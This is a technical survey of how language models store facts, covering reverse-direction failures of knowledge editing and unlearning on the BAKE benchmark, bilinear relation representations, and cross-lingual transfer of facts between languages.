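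BAKE's reverse questions all concern the new object. After an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, BAKE tests the model on the capital of England but not on the capital of France, which is the reverse of the replaced fact. The question about France would test more directly whether the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each direction. If one record served both directions, overwriting it should remove Paris as France's capital. The question about England requires more, because the model has to learn Paris as the answer and give up London, which it learned from other sentences.

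### Nine editing methods in both directions

Xu and colleagues tested nine editing methods. Six change the model's weights: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, plain fine-tuning of one layer, MEND (which trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes) and RECT (which limits how much an edit changes the weights). GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and add a separate memory. IKE leaves the model unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples of similar edits.

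These results are for Llama 3 8B. The first three columns of scores come from the one-to-one and one-to-many relations, and the last column comes from the other relations.

| Method | Forward question | Open reverse question | Yes-or-no reverse question | Yes-or-no, many-to-one and many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% | 13.35% |
| MEND | 84.36% | 0.52% | 7.33% | 3.52% |
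| MEMIT | 97.72% | 0.19% | 28.88% | 34.92% |
| ROME | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% | 44.66% |
| RECT | 98.88% | 0.27% | 38.86% | 41.33% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% | 40.54% |
| GRACE | 98.18% | 3.89% | 40.34% | 48.34% |
| WISE | 98.58% | 4.08% | 41.22% | 50.01% |
| IKE | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% | 73.98% |

The pattern was the same in the other five models, which ranged from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B and included Qwen 3. In these models, IKE scored between 36% and 54% on the open reverse question, while every other method scored below 9%.

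Xu and colleagues then checked whether the edits had partly shifted the model toward the new answer on the reverse question. In Llama 3, most methods left the average log-probability of the new answer (Paris) unchanged or slightly lower, and none noticeably reduced the probability of the old one (London). This is expected if α is small, because an update that hardly reaches the reverse question should leave the probabilities there about the same.

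It also fits Berglund and colleagues' finding that training a model on a fact in one order did not make the right name more likely in the other order. Xu and colleagues conclude that the edits change only the association from subject to object, and that the problem is more than a failure of recall. Their evidence supports this for the new fact, which the model had never seen in the reverse order.

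IKE does better because models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt. It still falls well short of the near-perfect scores that Berglund and colleagues got from facts in prompts, probably because their facts were invented and didn't conflict with anything the models had learned, whereas in BAKE the model has to set aside something it learned in training. Of the first 1,000 answers Llama 3 gave with IKE, about half were right, and most of the rest repeated the old answer. For example, after an edit that made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love", the model named the song when asked about Carmichael. But when asked who wrote "Tainted Love", it still named Ed Cobb, with both ROME and IKE.

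Putting the new fact in the prompt of a model already edited with ROME or MEMIT raised the reverse score, but not to the level IKE reached on the unedited model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the weight changes had damaged the model's ability to use its context.

### Yes-or-no questions overstate the reverse effect

ROME scores 34.86% on the yes-or-no questions and 0.24% on the open ones, but the higher score may not show partial success, because the unedited model may already give the edited answer to some yes-or-no questions. Xu and colleagues report a score of zero before editing for both kinds of question, though their filter checked only the open question. A model that prefers London to Paris in an open question may still say yes when asked whether Paris is the capital of England, since models sometimes lean towards agreeing. Guo and colleagues tested two unedited diffusion models on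 BAKE's yes-or-no questions and found scores of 30.6% for LLaDA and 18.2% for Dream. Nobody appears to have measured this baseline for the models in the table. If it is similar there, AlphaEdit's 30.24% could be no improvement.

A model can also answer "yes" because of the forward edit alone, just as it can pick the right option in a multiple-choice question with only the forward fact. When Guo and colleagues edited only the forward direction in two diffusion models, the share of yes answers rose by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream, while scores on the open reverse question changed by less than 0.2 points in both.

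Yes-or-no scores are therefore weak evidence about the reverse association. BAKE has no other reverse test for many-to-one and many-to-many relations, so it can't show whether an edit to Kafka's bibliography changed anything stored under Kafka's name. The same doubt applies to another test, in which Xu and colleagues edited the definitions of concepts and then asked yes-or-no questions about the reversed definitions. ROME put 99.8% of the new definitions into the larger Llama 2 model, which then answered 37.7% of the reversed questions correctly.

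### Models in which one edit changes both directions

The failures in BAKE might come from the editing methods or from the way the models store facts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that storage is the cause in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, using small models that they trained from scratch.

A bilinear structure, unlike the simple associative memory, makes use of the transposed matrix. Each relation r has a matrix M_r, and a fact is true when the score sᵀM_r o is high. Since

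sᵀM_r o = oᵀM_rᵀ s,

the transpose of M_r is the matrix for the inverse relation. A model that represents "husband" this way already has "wife", and the two cannot drift apart.

Kim and colleagues invented 1,000 families of ten people and wrote their relationships as short sentences. Half the families had all eight relations, such as husband, mother and son. For the other half, they left out every "father" and "mother" sentence, which a model could work out from the remaining ones. They trained 27 next-word models, using three random starts at each of nine levels of weight decay. All learned the training sentences perfectly. With weight decay below 1, none could reliably supply the missing parents. At higher levels, some got almost all of them right, while others trained with the same settings still failed.

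The models that had learned to reverse facts also differed in their hidden states from those that had not. Kim and colleagues fitted a matrix M_r for each relation to the hidden states of some families and tested it on others. In a model that had learned to reverse, the matrices picked the right relative more than 95% of the time at their best, in layers 6 to 9, compared with a third of the time for guessing among the eligible family members. The transposed "husband" matrix also identified wives. In a model that had not learned to reverse, accuracy stayed low in every layer and was often close to a third.

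They then edited single facts, changing who a woman's husband was by fine-tuning the output matrix of one feed-forward layer. Both groups of models learned the new husband almost perfectly. In the models that could answer reverse questions, the edit also changed the answers about who the new husband's wife and children were, and who the children's father was. In the other models, it almost never did. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted matrices predicted how far an edit spread, with an R² of 0.939.

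In the successful models, a change made through one form of the question also altered the other, so by the test for copies used here, they did not hold separate forward and reverse copies. This is the best evidence so far that a next-word model can store a relation in a form that works in both directions. But the task was easier than BAKE in one respect, because everyone in a family has the same middle and last names. A question about any member therefore narrows the answer to ten people, and an update written at one member's key can also affect relatives with similar keys. Shared names can't be the whole explanation, because the models that failed had the same names and the same edits.

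It is also unclear whether the bilinear structure causes edits to spread. Kim and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways, and did not remove the structure from a model to see whether edits stopped spreading. Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4, earlier than the layers where the structure was strongest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to take effect while the structure is still forming.

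Kim and colleagues say they have not checked whether large pretrained models contain such structures. The BAKE results suggest that if these models do, ordinary edits make little use of them. Plain fine-tuning of one layer, much the same method that Kim and colleagues used, changed 0.26% of the reverse answers in Llama 3.

### Writing a key from each side

A developer can also accept that the two directions are separate and edit both. Guo and colleagues did this in the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, based on an account of how such models look up a fact.

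A version of causal tracing that hid the subject instead of adding noise showed how LLaDA retrieves a fact. The first attention layer copied the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and feed-forward layers 1 to 8 then retrieved the fact. Restoring those parts together recovered about 94% of the lost probability. When the subject was hidden and the object left visible, the same steps took place at the object. A diffusion model can therefore form a key at "Paris" that combines Paris with "capital of" or, starting from the object, a key at "England" that combines England with "capital of". A next-word model lacks this symmetry because it attends only to earlier words.

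The method builds two edits from the statement "Paris is the capital of England". For the forward edit, it hides "England", reads the key at "Paris", and searches for a value that makes the model fill in "England". For the reverse edit, it hides "Paris", reads the key at "England", and searches for a value that makes the model fill in "Paris". It applies both edits to the same feed-forward layer using ROME's formula.

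The full version also hides some of the relation's words, in several patterns, and averages the keys. The update then responds to a range of phrasings instead of one sentence. Guo and colleagues compared these versions on BAKE:

| Edit | LLaDA, open reverse | LLaDA, yes-or-no | Dream, open reverse | Dream, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.35% | 30.59% | 20.26% | 18.15% |
| Forward key only | 22.52% | 38.88% | 20.13% | 32.13% |
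| Forward and reverse keys | 42.03% | 41.03% | 72.97% | 44.12% |
| Both, averaged over hidden relation words | 63.24% | 55.60% | 83.57% | 55.75% |

These scores count an open answer as correct if the model gives the new name a higher probability than the old one. Free-form answers are harder, so the 63.24% here is not comparable with IKE's 51.78% in Llama 3. The rows can be compared with each other, and they show that the forward edit did not improve answers to the open reverse question, even in models that read in both directions. This agrees with Jeon and colleagues' one-layer theory, where finding A from B and finding B from A use different stored numbers.

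The measurements of α match the scores. On reverse questions, α rose from 0.08 with the forward key to 0.56 once the edit included a reverse key, and to 0.61 in the full version. On prompts about other subjects it stayed at 0.03, so the wider edit did not start to affect unrelated facts. The amount of optimisation explains little of the last improvement in the table, since a version that used the hidden relation words with the same total number of training examples as the row above scored 63.81% in LLaDA.

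Guo and colleagues also prove that one key and one value can improve at most one direction. The proof assumes that a rank-one edit affects the answer in proportion to α, and that no single value suits both questions. It depends heavily on the second assumption, which is hard to dispute in this example because one question needs "England" and the other "Paris".

Their method therefore gives the model a second association for the new fact, so the edited model holds two copies by the definition used here. If a developer later used only a forward edit to move Paris back to France, the model would probably still name Paris as the capital of England.

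Training an edit in both directions does not replace giving it a second key. Guo and colleagues reproduce published results for BIRD, an editor for next-word models that adds forward and reverse objectives to the search for a new value. On BAKE's open reverse questions, BIRD scored 2.90% in GPT-J, compared with 2.80% for ROME. In Llama 2, BIRD scored 0.28% and ROME 0.26%. This is probably because the edit still responds mainly to the subject's key, however the value was trained.

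### Deleting a fact

Unlearning has no chosen key, but its loss is just as one-sided. For the fact that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the forget set usually contains the forward question and its answer. The forget term then reduces to minimising

log p(o | s, r) = log p(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | who is Tom Cruise's mother?).

The forget loss doesn't include the reverse probability, p(s | o, r⁻¹), which here is the probability of answering "Tom Cruise" when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The retain set doesn't include the reverse question either, unless someone added it by mistake.

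The reverse answer could still change through the shared weights. Unlearning subtracts the update η e kᵀ that ordinary training would add, where e is the error signal, so the output for a reverse question with key k′ moves by

−η (kᵀk′) e.

No C⁻¹ appears here, so the overlap between keys counts in full. With the two-component keys above, the reverse question would receive 60% of the change instead of 14%. This may be part of why fine-tuning disturbs other facts more than ROME does. In Llama 3, fine-tuning left 39% of BAKE's unrelated answers intact, while ROME left 54%. But e points away from "Pfeiffer", and the answer to the reverse question is "Tom Cruise", so even a change that spreads widely makes the mother's name less likely without directly making the son's less likely.

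*ReLearn* (2025) describes the effects of two common unlearning methods: gradient ascent, which maximises the error on the forget set, and negative preference optimisation, a gentler variant. Both lower the probability of the target word. If the model had several plausible answers, the next most likely one replaces it. If the model had put almost all its probability on one answer, the probability spreads over more or less random words. Either way, the method has changed what the model writes after the forward question, while the reverse answer appears after a different question.

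The content of the forget set can change this. If it contains whole passages, the loss covers every word, so a passage that mentions Pfeiffer before Cruise includes a term for the reverse direction. Unlearning a passage that opens with "Tom Cruise" would make his name less probable as an opening in general, the opposite of what Grosse and colleagues saw when a passage made "Zorald Pfaff" more probable whatever the topic. A model trained instead to refuse questions about Cruise's family may not refuse a question that names only Pfeiffer.

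Direct tests have not settled what happens to the reverse question when a fact is edited or deleted. *RWKU* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning 200 famous people, includes "reverse query" among nine kinds of adversarial question. Its main finding is that unlearned models leak more under adversarial and fill-in-the-blank questions than under plain ones. That finding pools all nine kinds, so it does not show how much of the leak came from reversal.

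*GONE* (2026) comes closer to the right test. For facts taken from Wikidata, it uses a language model to write an inverse question whose answer must be exactly the subject of the deleted fact, without naming that subject. It also includes questions about other facts about the same subject, which would show whether the unlearning had damaged everything the model could say about that person. However, the inverse question may include a description as well as the object's name, and a model could sometimes answer from the description alone.

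The claim that deleting a fact through the forward question leaves the reverse answer in place is therefore an inference from the form of the loss and from the editing experiments. The inference is stronger for facts the model could answer in both directions before the deletion, so a clean test would be limited to those. The tester would unlearn only the forward question, then ask the reverse question in open-ended form and compare its score with the score on questions about other facts with the same answer. If both scores fell equally, the reverse copy would have survived, and the developer would need to add the reverse question to the forget set.

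## When does a fact learned in one language become available in another?

A model that stored each fact once, in a form independent of wording, would answer alike in every language. Current models often don't.

### How often models answer alike

Cross-lingual consistency is the agreement between a model's answers in different languages. The simplest measure is the share of questions that get the same top answer in two languages. RankC also compares lower-ranked answers. The model ranks candidate answers in each language, and RankC averages the overlap between the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with the most weight on the top of the list. For example, if a model's top answers to "Paris is the capital of" are France, Belgium and Italy, in that order, and its top answers to the Hindi version are France, Spain and Belgium, the overlaps are 1, 1/2 and 2/3.

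In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured RankC between English and other languages for three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Aya). The table gives the lowest and highest of the three models' scores.

| Test | Consistency (RankC) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
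| Completing factual statements, 17 languages | 35.2–41.9% | 31.4–39.5% |
| Academic multiple choice, 14 languages | 65.3–66.6% | 49.1–55.7% |
| Common-sense multiple choice, 16 languages | 58.4–62.6% | 45.9–55.9% |

Multiple-choice scores are higher partly because two random rankings of four options share half of their top two on average. The rankings mostly disagree in the first row, which is the most relevant to stored facts.

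Consistency also depends on accuracy, because a model that is always right is always consistent. To separate the two, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct, and compares methods within each group. A model can also be consistent by being wrong in both languages, so *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and reports the fraction it also judges correctly in translation.

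Qi and colleagues found an extreme case of a model answering consistently across languages without knowing the answers. One method for improving consistency adjusts a model's hidden states while it answers. On the academic questions, this method raised Aya's consistency score (RankC) by 26.5 points but lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing, because Aya began choosing nearly the same letter every time.

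The most reliable method tested trains a model to rank candidates similarly in different languages. It raised Gemma's consistency on the factual statements by up to 20 points, but models trained on those statements barely changed on the academic questions. This suggests that the training taught the models to be consistent across languages on one kind of question without merging what they know in each language.

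Some answers can legitimately differ between languages. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal, to which a suitable answer is yes in English and no in Japanese. But models also vary on facts that don't depend on culture. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that free-form answers sampled repeatedly from four open models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Maverick, were unstable across languages. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), larger models answered more trivia questions correctly, but several with over 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

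Models sometimes answer questions more accurately in another language than in English. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, gave four models multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, in the original language and in English translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 72% in Chinese and 61% in English on the Chinese questions, 78% and 68% on the Korean ones, and 84% and 77% on the Arabic ones. GPT-4o-mini also did better in all three original languages. Mistral and Llama models did better in the original Chinese and Korean, but worse in the original Arabic. Machine translation may have garbled some of the English questions, but the results fit the idea that models recall a fact best in the language in which they read about it most.

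### Keeping a fact out of the second language

When a model gives the same answer in English and Persian, it may have learned the fact in English and transferred it to Persian, or it may have seen the fact in both languages during training, just as it may have seen a fact stated in both orders. Consistency scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled what a model read in Persian. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens of English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, plus some English so that it would not forget what it knew. Before this further training, they deleted sentences about 500 chosen facts covering 20 relations, such as place of birth and headquarters. Of the 500 facts, 386 were about subjects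 known worldwide and 114 were about subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world.

A model might also guess an answer from shallow cues, such as linking a Persian name with an Iranian city. Oji and colleagues therefore chose four wrong answers close to the right one, such as other major Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. The model's answer was whichever of the five completed sentences it gave the highest probability, so random guessing would score 20%. The English-only model scored 26%, which is a better baseline than random guessing.

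The table shows the results with these hard distractors. Its last two columns split the facts by whether the same model answered correctly in English.

| Persian training text | All facts, asked in Persian | Facts it got right in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
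| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Removing every sentence that named a subject cut the Persian text by 8.5%. Accuracy fell by 14 points, to 6.4 points above the English-only baseline. Removing a similar amount of random text, while keeping all sentences about the facts, had no such effect, so the loss came from the missing facts rather than the smaller corpus.

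When only the sentences that contained both subject and object were deleted, the model still answered correctly in Persian on 30.1% of the facts it got wrong in English, compared with 24.1% for the English-only model. Oji and colleagues suggest that it pieced the facts together from neighbouring sentences. Studies that remove only direct statements of a fact may therefore overestimate transfer.

Some transfer occurred. After the strictest removal, the model did 15.5 points better in Persian on facts it knew in English than on facts it didn't. The gap was 3.4 points for the English-only model, so the known facts were not simply easier to guess. But with 500 questions, sampling error alone is about two points on each score, so the overall gain of 6.4 points is small and imprecise.

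Easier distractors made transfer look larger. When the wrong answers were drawn at random from the same relation, the strictly filtered model answered correctly in Persian for 49.9% of the facts it knew in English, ten percentage points more than with hard distractors.

Transfer depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. Transfer was near the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, but reached 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Even for subjects with over a million mentions, the model that had read about them in Persian did far better, at 82%. Facts about Persian-related subjects transferred at 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for facts about other subjects. That comparison is weak because the model knew only roughly 24 of the Persian-related facts in English.

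The "very limited" transfer is harder to interpret partly because a model of this size doesn't learn facts well even from Persian text. A model trained only on the full Persian text scored 35.0%, hardly better than the 32.4% scored by the model that had read English but no Persian sentences about the subjects.

Removing every mention of Albert Einstein also removes his name in Persian script, so the model may hold the fact in a form it could use in Persian and still fail to recognise the subject. Oji and colleagues tested this by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that kept the name, and accuracy fell further than with deletion. When they phrased the test as questions and answers, however, accuracy was 2.9 points higher with the neutral sentences than with deletion. The neutral sentences also don't identify the person, so an unrecognised name may still explain some of the failures.

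### Small models and two artificial languages

Real languages differ in too many ways for this kind of experiment to show why transfer fails, so Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts in two artificial languages (*Beyond the Rosetta Stone*). Most of the models had six layers and about two million parameters.

The facts were the cities and years in which invented people were born and died. Each language was a set of sentence templates, usually five for each kind of fact, made of random words with slots for the person and the answer. The two languages shared names, cities and years but no template words.

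Some of the facts were parallel data, which the model saw in every template of both languages. For the rest, Blum and colleagues chose one language, trained the model on some of that language's templates, and held back at least one to test recall within the language. They used the other language's templates to test transfer. The parallel share ranged from 0% to 30% of the facts, while the total amount of training text stayed the same.

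Every model recalled more than 99% of the facts in new templates in the same language, but accuracy across languages ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. Within a language, one model was perfect on both years and cities. Across languages, it was perfect on years but not on cities.

### The early split and the unification score

To see why some models transferred facts better than others, Blum and colleagues used cosine similarity to check whether two sentences with the same answer led to similar hidden states just before the answer. The models that transferred poorly went through an early phase, around checkpoint 564, in which hidden states were more similar for sentences in the same language than for sentences with the same meaning. Models that later transferred well did not go through this phase.

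They summarised the pattern as a language unification score:

U = E[sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)].

X is the set of states for one fact in one language, Y is the set for the same fact in the other language, and sim is the average cosine similarity between two sets. sim(X, X) compares different sentences in the same language. If sentences about Alice Brown's birthplace have a similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.6 across languages, that fact contributes 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67. A score of 1 means that changing the language affects the states no more than changing the template does.

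Across training runs, the score correlated with accuracy across languages at 0.97. Blum and colleagues also computed it from the gradients of training examples, which gave a correlation of 0.94. The gradient version is closer to a test of storage, because two sentences with similar gradients change the same weights in similar ways, so learning a fact from one also strengthens the answer to the other.

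These correlations don't show that similar states cause transfer. The share of parallel facts also rose with accuracy, and could have raised both similarity and transfer. The score is still useful for choosing among models because it needs only training examples and identified models that transferred well about as reliably as a small test set did. An untrained model also scores about 1 because it doesn't yet distinguish languages or facts, so Blum and colleagues multiplied the score by accuracy within a language when choosing checkpoints.

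A simplified calculation shows how a split by language could produce separate copies. Suppose that the key for a fact is f + cg in one language and f − cg in the other, where f represents the fact, g represents the language, and both are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Plain gradient training on the first key changes the output at the second by a fraction

α = (1 − c²) / (1 + c²)

of the change at the first. If c is 0.2, α is 0.92, and the fact carries over almost completely. If c is 0.5, α is 0.6, and if c is 1, α is 0. A stronger language signal thus makes the memory treat the two sentences as unrelated, although both contain the same f.

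### Informativeness and extractability

Blum and colleagues trace the split to two properties of the training data: whether the language is informative, meaning that knowing it helps to predict the answer, and whether it is extractable, meaning that it is easy to recognise.

Real text is informative in this sense because Spanish text, for example, mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does. Suppose the only birth cities are Bern and Madrid, equally common overall. A model that has learned nothing about the people has an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69. If 90% of the answers in one language are Bern and 90% in the other are Madrid, the model can cut that loss to 0.33 using the language alone, before it has learned anyone's birthplace. Blum and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that networks first learn the features that explain the most variation in their data.

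One experiment tested how the balance of answers between languages affects transfer. It started with a dataset in which fewer than 10% of the facts appeared in both languages and some answers were, by chance, more common in one language. Two versions were then made by adding the same number of new facts. In the balanced version, the additions made every answer equally common in both languages. In the imbalanced version, they went to the language in which the answer was already more common. Transfer was consistently worst in the imbalanced version. Balancing the answers improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages, so a model can learn to transfer facts between languages without seeing translations.

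To vary extractability, they changed how the model split text into tokens. With one token per word, every template word reveals its language, whereas with one token per character, a model has to read several characters before it can tell. This change also affects much else about training, so they compared two versions of the character model. In the first, all templates were in lower case. In the second, one language was in upper case, which made the language easy to detect again. The all-lower-case models did best at every share of parallel data. Because the two versions differed only in letter case, this is good evidence that making the language harder to detect improves transfer.

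More templates per language also helped. In further runs where single words no longer identified the language, more templates made it harder to sort sentences into two groups. Ten times as many facts or ten times as much training made no difference. The language signal remained in the hidden states after the model learned the facts, although it no longer helped to predict those facts.

### What this predicts for scripts and vocabulary

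If Blum and colleagues are right, a language with its own script should share facts less easily, since a single character is enough to identify it. They point out that Greek, though related to most European languages, shows little correlation with them in studies of factual recall. Indonesian is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, and transfers to and from English better than other Asian languages do. By the same reasoning, shared vocabulary should help transfer because it makes the language harder to identify.

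Blum and colleagues checked the prediction about vocabulary on four pretrained models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. They ran translations of the same 2,000 sentences through each model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For each language they collected the set of tokens, V, and then computed the overlap with English as

S = |V_A ∩ V_B| / |V_A ∪ V_B|,

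the number of tokens that both languages use divided by the number that either uses. This overlap had an average correlation of 0.69 with factual consistency, ranging from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. When they repeated the analysis with other source languages, the overlap explained almost none of the variation for Chinese and Japanese. Languages that share tokens with English may also have more training text, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the experiments with small models.

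Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested the effect of script with a different method. They kept a statement such as "Paris is the capital of" in English, replaced only the subject with its name in another language, and compared the model's predictions to see whether it treats the two names as referring to the same thing. Names in a non-Latin script changed the predictions more than names in the Latin script did, but the effect was small in models that use one network to read the input and another to write the output, such as Google's mT5.

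One of Ai and colleagues' results goes against Blum and colleagues' account, which predicts that a larger vocabulary makes languages easier to tell apart and so reduces transfer. Ai and colleagues compared two similar models with vocabularies of about 250,000 and 900,000 tokens. The larger vocabulary gave slightly better consistency, although it reduced the overlap between languages. They suggest that the model with the larger vocabulary relied less on matching pieces of words and more on matching meanings. But vocabulary may not be the only cause, since a larger vocabulary also needs more training data.

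The small-model experiments also left out much of what makes real languages different. They used only two artificial languages, which had templates but no grammar. The most important limit is that the names of people and cities were the same tokens in both languages. A model could start from the same token for Alice Brown when recalling her birthplace in either language, and the city it had to produce was the same token too. English and Persian texts about Albert Einstein use different tokens for his name and his birthplace.

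### When even the names differ

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed that common starting point. They trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on two languages at once, and added documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted the accuracy on questions in language A as

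accuracy = c + β_A N_A + β_B N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the number of documents stating the fact in each language. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of a document in the other language, compared with one in the language of the question. A ratio of 100% would mean that the language of the document doesn't matter.

For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged 0.9% across the two directions in the smaller model, so reading a fact about 110 times in one language is worth as much as reading it once in the other. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in the 7-billion-parameter model. These values are rough because they come from a straight-line fit, while accuracy rises more slowly with each repetition. They could still explain why Oji and colleagues found transfer mainly for subjects with at least 100,000 mentions in English, since the effect of many documents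 adds up even if each is worth only 1%.

Next, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. The copies had the same words, grammar and division into tokens, but each token had a different number in the second copy, so a model had no direct way to tell that the copies matched. The ratio was −2.6%, which is within measurement noise of zero. It stayed at about zero in the larger model, and when both copies contained the same documents. The models arranged the two sets of token vectors in similar shapes but did not place matching tokens together.

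This result shows that facts can stay separated by language even without differences in grammar, culture or data quality. It also suggests that balancing the data has limits. In Blum and colleagues' experiments, the right answer was the same token in both languages, so after balancing, knowing the language did not help predict it. With the two copies of English, the right answer is always a different token in each copy, so a model must use the language to predict it.

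Forcing the copies to share part of their token vectors helped once the shared part was large enough. A document in the other copy was worth 8.6% of a native one when the copies shared 20% of each vector, and 82.7% when they shared 50%. Starting the two copies with identical vectors and then letting them change gave 78.6%, so training partly undid the initial match.

For real languages, Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the ratio for English and Arabic from 0.9% to 12.6% in the smaller model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the larger one. With Russian, it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. Three controls show that it was the shared meaning that mattered:

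- A shuffled dictionary, which mapped Arabic words to unrelated English ones, gave 3.0%.
- Writing the Arabic words in Latin letters gave −0.3%.
- Two copies of English that shared tokens, but with the meanings scrambled, gave −2.6%.

Oji and colleagues suggest that transliterated text might help make facts learned in English available in Persian. The result for Latin letters makes that less promising for distant languages, and Ai and colleagues also found that transliteration did not improve consistency. The Latin-letter result is also a problem for a simple reading of extractability, because a shared alphabet should make two languages harder to tell apart. Shared tokens seem to help when they mean the same thing in both languages, as names do in Blum and colleagues' data and as related words often do in languages such as Spanish and Italian.

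Most of the gap remained after word-by-word translation, so tokens explain only part of it. Gaber and colleagues point to errors in their dictionary and to real differences between the languages. They also conclude that a model that learns a fact separately in each language stores it twice. Their results fit this conclusion, but they did not confirm it by editing the fact in one language.

### Does parallel data help?

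In Blum and colleagues' models, a larger share of parallel data improved transfer between languages. They attribute this to balance, because a fact stated in both languages adds the same answer to each and so makes the language less predictive of the answer. If they are right, translation is one way to balance the data, and other ways might also work.

Results from more realistic training are less encouraging. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) compares models trained with different proportions of translated sentences. Models trained without translations matched their representations of different languages about as closely as models trained with them. At most, translations sped up sharing early in training and reduced the number of neurons that respond to only one language.

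Mixing languages within a text gives conflicting results. Ai and colleagues found that models were more consistent when trained on sentences with some words swapped into another language, or when trained to match words with their translations. Ordinary instruction training with parallel examples helped little. However, when Gaber and colleagues mixed languages during pretraining, the value of a foreign document rose only to 2.2%. Training the models to give matching passages similar internal states raised it only to 2.5%.

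The two groups measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Ai and colleagues asked about real facts that the models might have read in many languages, where a closer match between names could make stored facts easier to recall. Gaber and colleagues measured whether reading a new fact in one language taught it in another. Training could improve recall of stored facts without improving the transfer of new ones.

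*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) studied facts that bilingual models could recall in both languages, excluding those whose answers are spelled the same in both, such as "Paris". The researchers identified the neurons that mattered for a fact in one language and switched them off while asking about it in the other. This reduced recall more than switching off neurons for a different fact, so the two languages shared some of the storage. But switching off neurons identified in the language of the question usually reduced recall much more, which suggests that the models also relied on associations specific to each language.

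## Inside a multilingual model, do languages use the same stored fact?

One way to test whether two languages use the same stored fact is to switch off neurons, as *Alignment without Transfer* did. Other researchers have traced questions through a model layer by layer to find where processing in the two languages converges, or have edited a fact in one language and asked the model about it in another. Tracing shows how the model processes a question, but editing gives better evidence of what its weights store.

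### Reading a hidden state, or replacing it

A model turns its final hidden state into a prediction by multiplying it by an output matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix, usually after the model's final normalisation step, to the hidden state h of an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W_U h).

Decoding a layer's activations into words gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Suppose a model reads a question in Chinese about the capital of Canada, and at layer 20 the top-ranked word is the English "Ottawa". This suggests that the model has found the answer but has not yet put it into Chinese.

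The inference can fail because training fits the output matrix only to final states. Earlier layers may express the same information differently, so a word missing from the readout may still be present in the state. The lens also can't show whether later layers use the word that appears in the readout. The tuned lens, a variant, learns a correction for each layer that predicts the final state from that layer's state. This makes early layers easier to read, but the corrected readout may show the language of the final answer before the model has switched to it.

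Activation patching, like the restoring step in causal tracing, copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. If the answer changes, the copied state must carry information that later layers can use. But patching does not identify the weights that produced the state. If English and Hindi each had their own association but both produced the same vector, patching that vector would give the same result as if the two languages shared one association.

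### The relation arrives before the language

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used patching on English and ten other languages. They studied mT5 and two next-word models, XGLM with 7.5 billion parameters and EuroLLM with 9 billion. They kept only facts that the model completed correctly, which left the next-word models with too few examples in three or four languages.

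In each test, they took the hidden state at the last token of an English prompt and put it in the same place in a different prompt. The answer that came out showed what the state already contained. These examples illustrate the three set-ups, with "France's capital is" as the English prompt each time:

| Prompt that receives the state | Answer | What the state carries |
|---|---|---|
| "The language spoken in Germany is" | Berlin | The relation, but not yet the object |
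| Spanish: the official language of France is | París | The relation, but not yet the language |
| Spanish: the capital of the United Kingdom is | London, not Londres | The relation and the language, but not yet the object |

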